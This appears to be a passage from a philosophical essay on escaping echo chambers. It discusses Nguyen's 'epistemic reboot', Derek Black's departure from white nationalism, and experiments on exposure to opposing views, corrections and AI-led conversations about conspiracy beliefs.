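The teenager who grew up in an echo chamber heard his parents' views first, and this gave them an advantage, although by Kelly's principle the order of evidence shouldn't matter. To escape, he has to undo that advantage, and he can't do this one belief at a time. If he wonders whether the newspapers lie, he will think about what he knows of their owners, which he learned from the people who told him the newspapers lie.

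Nguyen calls his solution a social epistemic reboot. The teenager would temporarily suspend all his background beliefs, especially those about whom to trust. He would then start learning again, giving every source the same tentative trust and withdrawing it only when he found a reason to.

Descartes had a similar worry, because he had accepted falsehoods as a child and had since built many other beliefs on them. He resolved to trust nobody and to accept only what was certain. Nguyen's reboot is less demanding, because the person doing it may assume that things are as they seem and believe what other people say.

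Turner's *Online Echo Chambers, Online Epistemic Bubbles, and Open-Mindedness* describes a smaller version of Nguyen's proposal, in which a person suspends only her beliefs about which sources are credible, and only on the subject the echo chamber covers, such as vaccination. This sounds more manageable, but it may leave too many of her other beliefs in place. Suppose she resets her trust in doctors but still believes that a vaccine has killed thousands of children. As soon as a doctor denies it, she will have a reason to distrust doctors again. Nguyen wants people to suspend their other beliefs too, because an echo chamber may have supplied them to protect its view of outsiders.

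Nguyen admits that a full reboot may be psychologically impossible. Someone who suspended every belief would also have nothing left to test a source with. Kelly's principle doesn't seem to require that, because it concerns a person's total evidence, which includes what his parents told him. The teenager could keep all of it and ask how much weight he would give his parents' word if he had grown up next door and heard it for the first time today. That is still difficult, but people do something like it when they reread an old argument and wonder why it convinced them.

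A reboot also doesn't change which sources a person meets. If the teenager trusts everyone equally but still lives with his family, he will hear twenty people on one side and perhaps two on the other. He would have corrected for the order in which he encountered his evidence, but his sample would still be lopsided, so he would also need to get out of a bubble.

Even if the teenager could reboot his beliefs, he would need a reason to start. A reboot makes sense only for someone who suspects that his beliefs are systematically wrong, and the teenager has a coherent explanation for everything he hears. Nguyen therefore thinks that members of an echo chamber may be able to escape in theory but have little reason to try. He hopes that a member who comes to trust an outsider might begin to see the problem.

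### Derek Black

Nguyen's example is R. Derek Black, who now uses the pronouns they and she. Black grew up in Florida as the expected heir to the American white nationalist movement. Their father, Don Black, was a former Ku Klux Klan leader who founded Stormfront, the movement's main website. Their godfather was David Duke, another former Klan leader. Yonker tells the story in a profile that draws on Black's memoir and a 2024 interview. Black's parents took them out of public school after third grade, fearing it would corrupt the child's beliefs. At ten, Black set up a children's version of Stormfront, and a radio show followed. In 2008 Black won a seat on a county Republican committee with 167 of 287 votes, but the party refused to seat them.

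In Fresh Air's *How A Rising Star Of White Nationalism Broke Free From The Movement*, Black recalls that their family taught them that people who denied racial differences were lying to themselves because they wanted to believe in equality. So when Black went to New College of Florida, a small, liberal college, in autumn 2010, their parents weren't worried. In an interview on WUWM (2018), Black said they were confident they had already heard the arguments against their views and worked out what was wrong with them.

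Black hid their politics during the first semester and made friends, including Juan, an immigrant from Peru, and Matthew Stevenson, an Orthodox Jew who shared Black's love of music. In early 2011, while Black was studying in Munich, someone revealed Black's identity on the student forum. Black could read the argument that followed. Some students wanted to ostracise them, while others hoped the college might change them. According to a review of *Rising out of hatred* in Iowa City Public Library's catalogue, one student wrote that violence against white supremacists would be "very productive". When Black returned in the autumn, many students shunned them, some heckled them at a campus festival, and protesters shut down the college.

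Stevenson instead texted Black, "What are you doing Friday night?", according to The Forward's *Shabbat dinner helped turn around this ex white supremacist*. He was inviting Black to the Shabbat dinners he held in his apartment for a mixed group of friends. Another regular, Moshe Ash, came from a family of Hungarian Jews whom the Nazis had almost wiped out. Stevenson and Ash had already read more than 4,000 of Black's posts on Stormfront. Yet in the two years Black attended, white nationalism never came up. They talked about music, theology, history and campus gossip. Stevenson wanted Black to think of him, a particular person, when Black's family talked about Jews.

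Another friend, Allison, opposed the invitations at first. She later challenged Black more directly than anyone else, going through white nationalist claims point by point and showing where they relied on misused statistics. She and Black eventually became a couple.

Black gave up the theory of a Jewish conspiracy fairly early but went on believing in racial differences. Black also gave up Holocaust denial early, after studying history and finding no evidence for it. Black remained active in the movement, even organising a conference, then gradually stopped posting and neglected the radio show. Allison thought that drifting away wasn't enough, because Black's public statements were still hurting people. In July 2013 Black wrote to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, describing a "slow but steady disaffiliation" (quoted in Religion & Politics' *The White Flight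 of Derek Black*, 2016). The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Take the Money and Run* (2016) reports that over the same long weekend Black changed their name and cashed a bequest from a wealthy racist.

Black then spent years catching up on what they had missed, from rap and Arabic literature to mainstream news. Nguyen calls this a real reboot, which Black carried out with a general attitude of trust.

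### What one departure can show

For Nguyen, the turning point came when Stevenson won Black's trust. He says almost everyone shunned Black until the invitations began, but in Yonker's fuller account, Stevenson and Black became friends before Black was exposed, and some students never shunned Black at all. Friendship alone had not been enough to change Black's views. As a child, Black had Jewish, black and Hispanic friends at school but kept them apart from the family's politics, and Black did the same in the first semester at New College.

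The shunning ended that arrangement. In PBS's *They Were the Poster Child for the KKK* (2024), Black says they felt ostracised by the students who spoke out, but also felt they had to answer for the harm they were doing. Earlier, though, hostility alone had strengthened Black's loyalty. When Black was ten, a television audience jeered at Black's father, and Black concluded that outsiders were angry because they didn't understand the family.

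Black may have needed both the protests and the dinners to leave the movement. The protests made it hard to be a white nationalist and a popular student at once, and the dinners meant Black would still have company after leaving. But Allison's arguments and Black's history courses came in the same two years, so we can't separate the effects of each. We also know about Black's case because Black left. If Stevenson's method worked on one guest in fifty, we would probably have no memoirs from the other forty-nine, or from people whose classmates only shunned them.

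The case supports Nguyen's view of trust better than it supports his reboot. He says people can't dismantle an echo chamber one belief at a time, but Black did roughly that, and the years of open-minded catching up came mostly afterwards. Perhaps each belief Black dropped made the people who had taught it seem a little less credible, which made the next belief easier to examine.

Black learned only later, from a journalist's book, how hard the dinners had been on the hosts. After Black went home, the others would say that the invitations were making their lives worse and ask why they continued them. Anyone who recommends befriending extremists should consider the burden on the people who would do it.

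### The cost of leaving

Black told Yonker that contradicting the movement's facts and arguments "didn't feel dangerous", but separating from their family did. A Chapter 16 review of the journalist Eli Saslow's book about Black reports that Don Black felt betrayed and that the rest of the family saw the younger Black as a dupe or a traitor. By 2018 Black and their parents were speaking again, though tensely.

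By the end of college, Black had no facts left to support white nationalism but still did not want to condemn their family. This persuaded Black that their beliefs had depended on love and on wanting to belong, which was unsettling because they had always claimed to follow the evidence. Such beliefs are close to what Williams calls socially adaptive beliefs.

It also suggests another explanation of the dinners. Nguyen thinks they worked by making an outsider trustworthy, but they may have worked by leaving Black with less to lose from changing sides. If Nguyen is right, Black should have become more willing to believe what Stevenson said, whereas if the second explanation is right, Black should have become more willing to examine the movement's claims no matter who questioned them. Stevenson deliberately said nothing about white nationalism, so the dinners gave Black little testimony to believe,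 which slightly favours the second explanation. Allison's arguments probably did depend on trust, because Black had to take her reading of the research seriously.

Most people who change their minds will lose less than Black did, and Spelman and colleagues found that American partisans expect more rejection than they would get. A single ally can also make it much easier to disagree with a group, as it did for Asch's students. If Nora joined Victor at his table, she would find out what he knows about the test results, and the next person with doubts would have two people to sit with.

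### What happens when people hear the other side

Nguyen says that exposure to outsiders is useless or worse for people in echo chambers. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) seems to be the study that best supports him. The researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly chosen group $11 each to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side, though participants didn't know beforehand that it would do this. Participants could earn up to $18 more by taking weekly quizzes that checked whether they were reading the messages.

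On a seven-point scale of political opinion, the Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative than those who didn't. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance. Bail and colleagues also estimated an effect of 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly, but only 53 did, and the calculation in effect attributes the whole group's change to them. The 0.12 estimate is safer, and it amounts to about a tenth of a standard deviation after a month of messages that people had to be paid to follow.

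The messages came from prominent partisans, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters. A Republican could have found the messages irritating without having learned to distrust all outsiders. Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift, and they warn against assuming that opposing views would have this effect everywhere.

Corrections of particular facts have a much better record. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. This became known as the backfire effect. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) tested for it on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and did not find it once. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections moved liberals significantly towards the facts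 on 85 per cent of the issues, moderates on 96 per cent and conservatives on 83 per cent. An earlier version of the study, covered by Poynter (2016), had found one backfire among 36 topics, also about Iraq's weapons. *Processing political misinformation* reports that Nyhan and Reifler's own result did not recur when they repeated the test in 2006, and its two new experiments found no such effect either.

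Psychologists had also worried that repeating a myth to correct it would make the myth more familiar and so more believable. One experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found weak signs of this, but two further experiments found substantial evidence against it. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* also reports failing to reproduce an earlier finding that correcting vaccine myths backfired.

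These results count against the idea that people generally respond to unwelcome evidence by believing the opposite more strongly. They don't contradict Bail and colleagues, who measured opinions about policy. Someone can accept that a politician misquoted the crime figures and still want longer prison sentences.

The largest experiment changed what people saw without paying them to read anything. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, during the 2020 American election. For three months, they showed a random half of 23,377 consenting users less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such content made up 53.7 per cent of what the control group saw and 36.2 per cent of what the treated group saw. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes,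 including hostility towards the other party, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

Much of what replaced the like-minded content had no clear political leaning. Posts from sources on the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, or by about 16 posts a day. If around 7 per cent of those extra posts were political, as was typical on Facebook, the treated users saw roughly one more political post a day from the other side. It isn't surprising that this changed nobody's mind, especially in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

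Nguyen expects exposure to burst a bubble and to strengthen an echo chamber. Here it did neither, which is awkward for both parts of his account, though he could reply that the exposure was too slight to have any effect.

A conversation can weaken a person's belief in a conspiracy theory. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then discussed the theory in writing with a chatbot built on a large language model, which responded to their specific evidence. After three exchanges, their belief had fallen by about 20 per cent on average, and it was still that much lower two months later. Someone who began at 80 on a 100-point scale would have ended at about 64, with more doubt but still leaning towards belief.

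Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found similar reductions when they told participants that they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that people didn't listen only because a machine seemed to have no side. The conversations dealt with the participants' own reasons, as Allison dealt with Black's, whereas most exposure consists of messages that people wrote for somebody else.

Other researchers hope to reach people in advance by teaching them to recognise the typical signs of misinformation, an approach known as inoculation. In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams doubts that there are reliable signs to teach. Emotional language, for example, is often appropriate, while the unemotional phrase "enhanced interrogation" conceals torture. People in an echo chamber could also teach the same lesson, using the mainstream press as their example of misinformation.

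### Whether the participants were in echo chambers

None of these experiments selected people for their distrust of outsiders. The Republicans on Twitter and the Facebook users with like-minded friends may include many members of echo chambers or very few. The people in Costello and colleagues' study are the most likely to belong to echo chambers, but someone can pick up a theory about the Kennedy assassination from a documentary without joining a community that discredits everyone else.

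An average can also hide the effect on people in what Nguyen calls echo chambers. Suppose a tenth of the participants are in echo chambers and move 0.3 standard deviations away from the opposing view, while everyone else moves 0.05 towards it. The average change is 0.015 towards the opposing view, which would have counted as no effect even in the Facebook experiment. Nyhan and colleagues made 272 comparisons between subgroups, including by how extreme people's politics were and how much like-minded content they had seen, and found no differences. They did not compare people by how much they distrusted outsiders.

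Nguyen could be right about echo chambers, but the experiments give a reason not to diagnose one too quickly. If most people who hold a false belief will shift their view a little when someone answers their reasons for it, it is worth trying this before concluding that they are unreachable. A test of his proposal would first measure participants' distrust. Some would then spend several weeks with a friendly outsider before hearing any evidence, while others would hear the evidence straight away.

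### When to be open-minded

A reboot requires extraordinary open-mindedness. Turner follows the philosopher Heather Battaly in defining open-mindedness as a disposition to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options, such as ideas, evidence and sources. Someone who reboots has to take every option seriously, relevant or not. That would be a fault in most people, but Turner argues that it can be a virtue in someone whose echo chamber is full of falsehoods, because that person can't tell which options deserve attention.

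Battaly argues that people who already know the truth should sometimes be closed-minded. Suppose a climate scientist comes across a forum full of false climate claims. If she debates the claims with an open mind, onlookers may think they are respectable, and she will lose time she could have spent on research. She might also begin to doubt what she knows. Battaly thinks the scientist should post a refutation or report the false stories without reconsidering her own view. Battaly doesn't conclude that closed-mindedness is a good general habit.

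One could object that neither extreme is ever a virtue, and that people should always be open to exactly the relevant options. But people disagree about what counts as relevant. Turner imagines Cindy, who grew up in an online community that denies climate change, and Michael, who grew up in one that accepts it. Both dismiss the other side. If an option is relevant only when a person has good reason to think it plausible, Cindy may not be closed-minded, since everything she has learned makes climate science look implausible. If an option is relevant whenever it is objectively likely to be true, Cindy is closed-minded and Michael isn't. Battaly prefers to count an option as relevant if it is widespread in the person's surroundings. By that test, even a climate scientist who dismisses a popular falsehood is closed-minded, though she is right to be.

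Turner replies that telling Cindy to consider only what is objectively likely would be useless, because she can't identify it. That seems right, but Turner's own advice has a similar problem. It is to be very open-minded if an echo chamber has misled you and closed-minded if you know the truth, and Cindy believes she knows the truth. She could even borrow an argument that Turner quotes from Ernest Sosa: if you know something, any evidence against it must be misleading, so you should ignore it. The argument overlooks defeaters, since strong new evidence can take knowledge away.

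Turner's account is therefore better for judging people than for advising them. Advice has to work for someone who can't tell whether she is Cindy or Michael. Each of them could occasionally test the other side on a small question that both communities would settle in the same way, such as whether the local river will freeze this winter as often as it did in their grandparents' time. They could write down what each side predicts and check the result. One winter would prove little, but after several, Cindy might have a reason to question her trust in the people she relies on. Michael would have lost only a little time.
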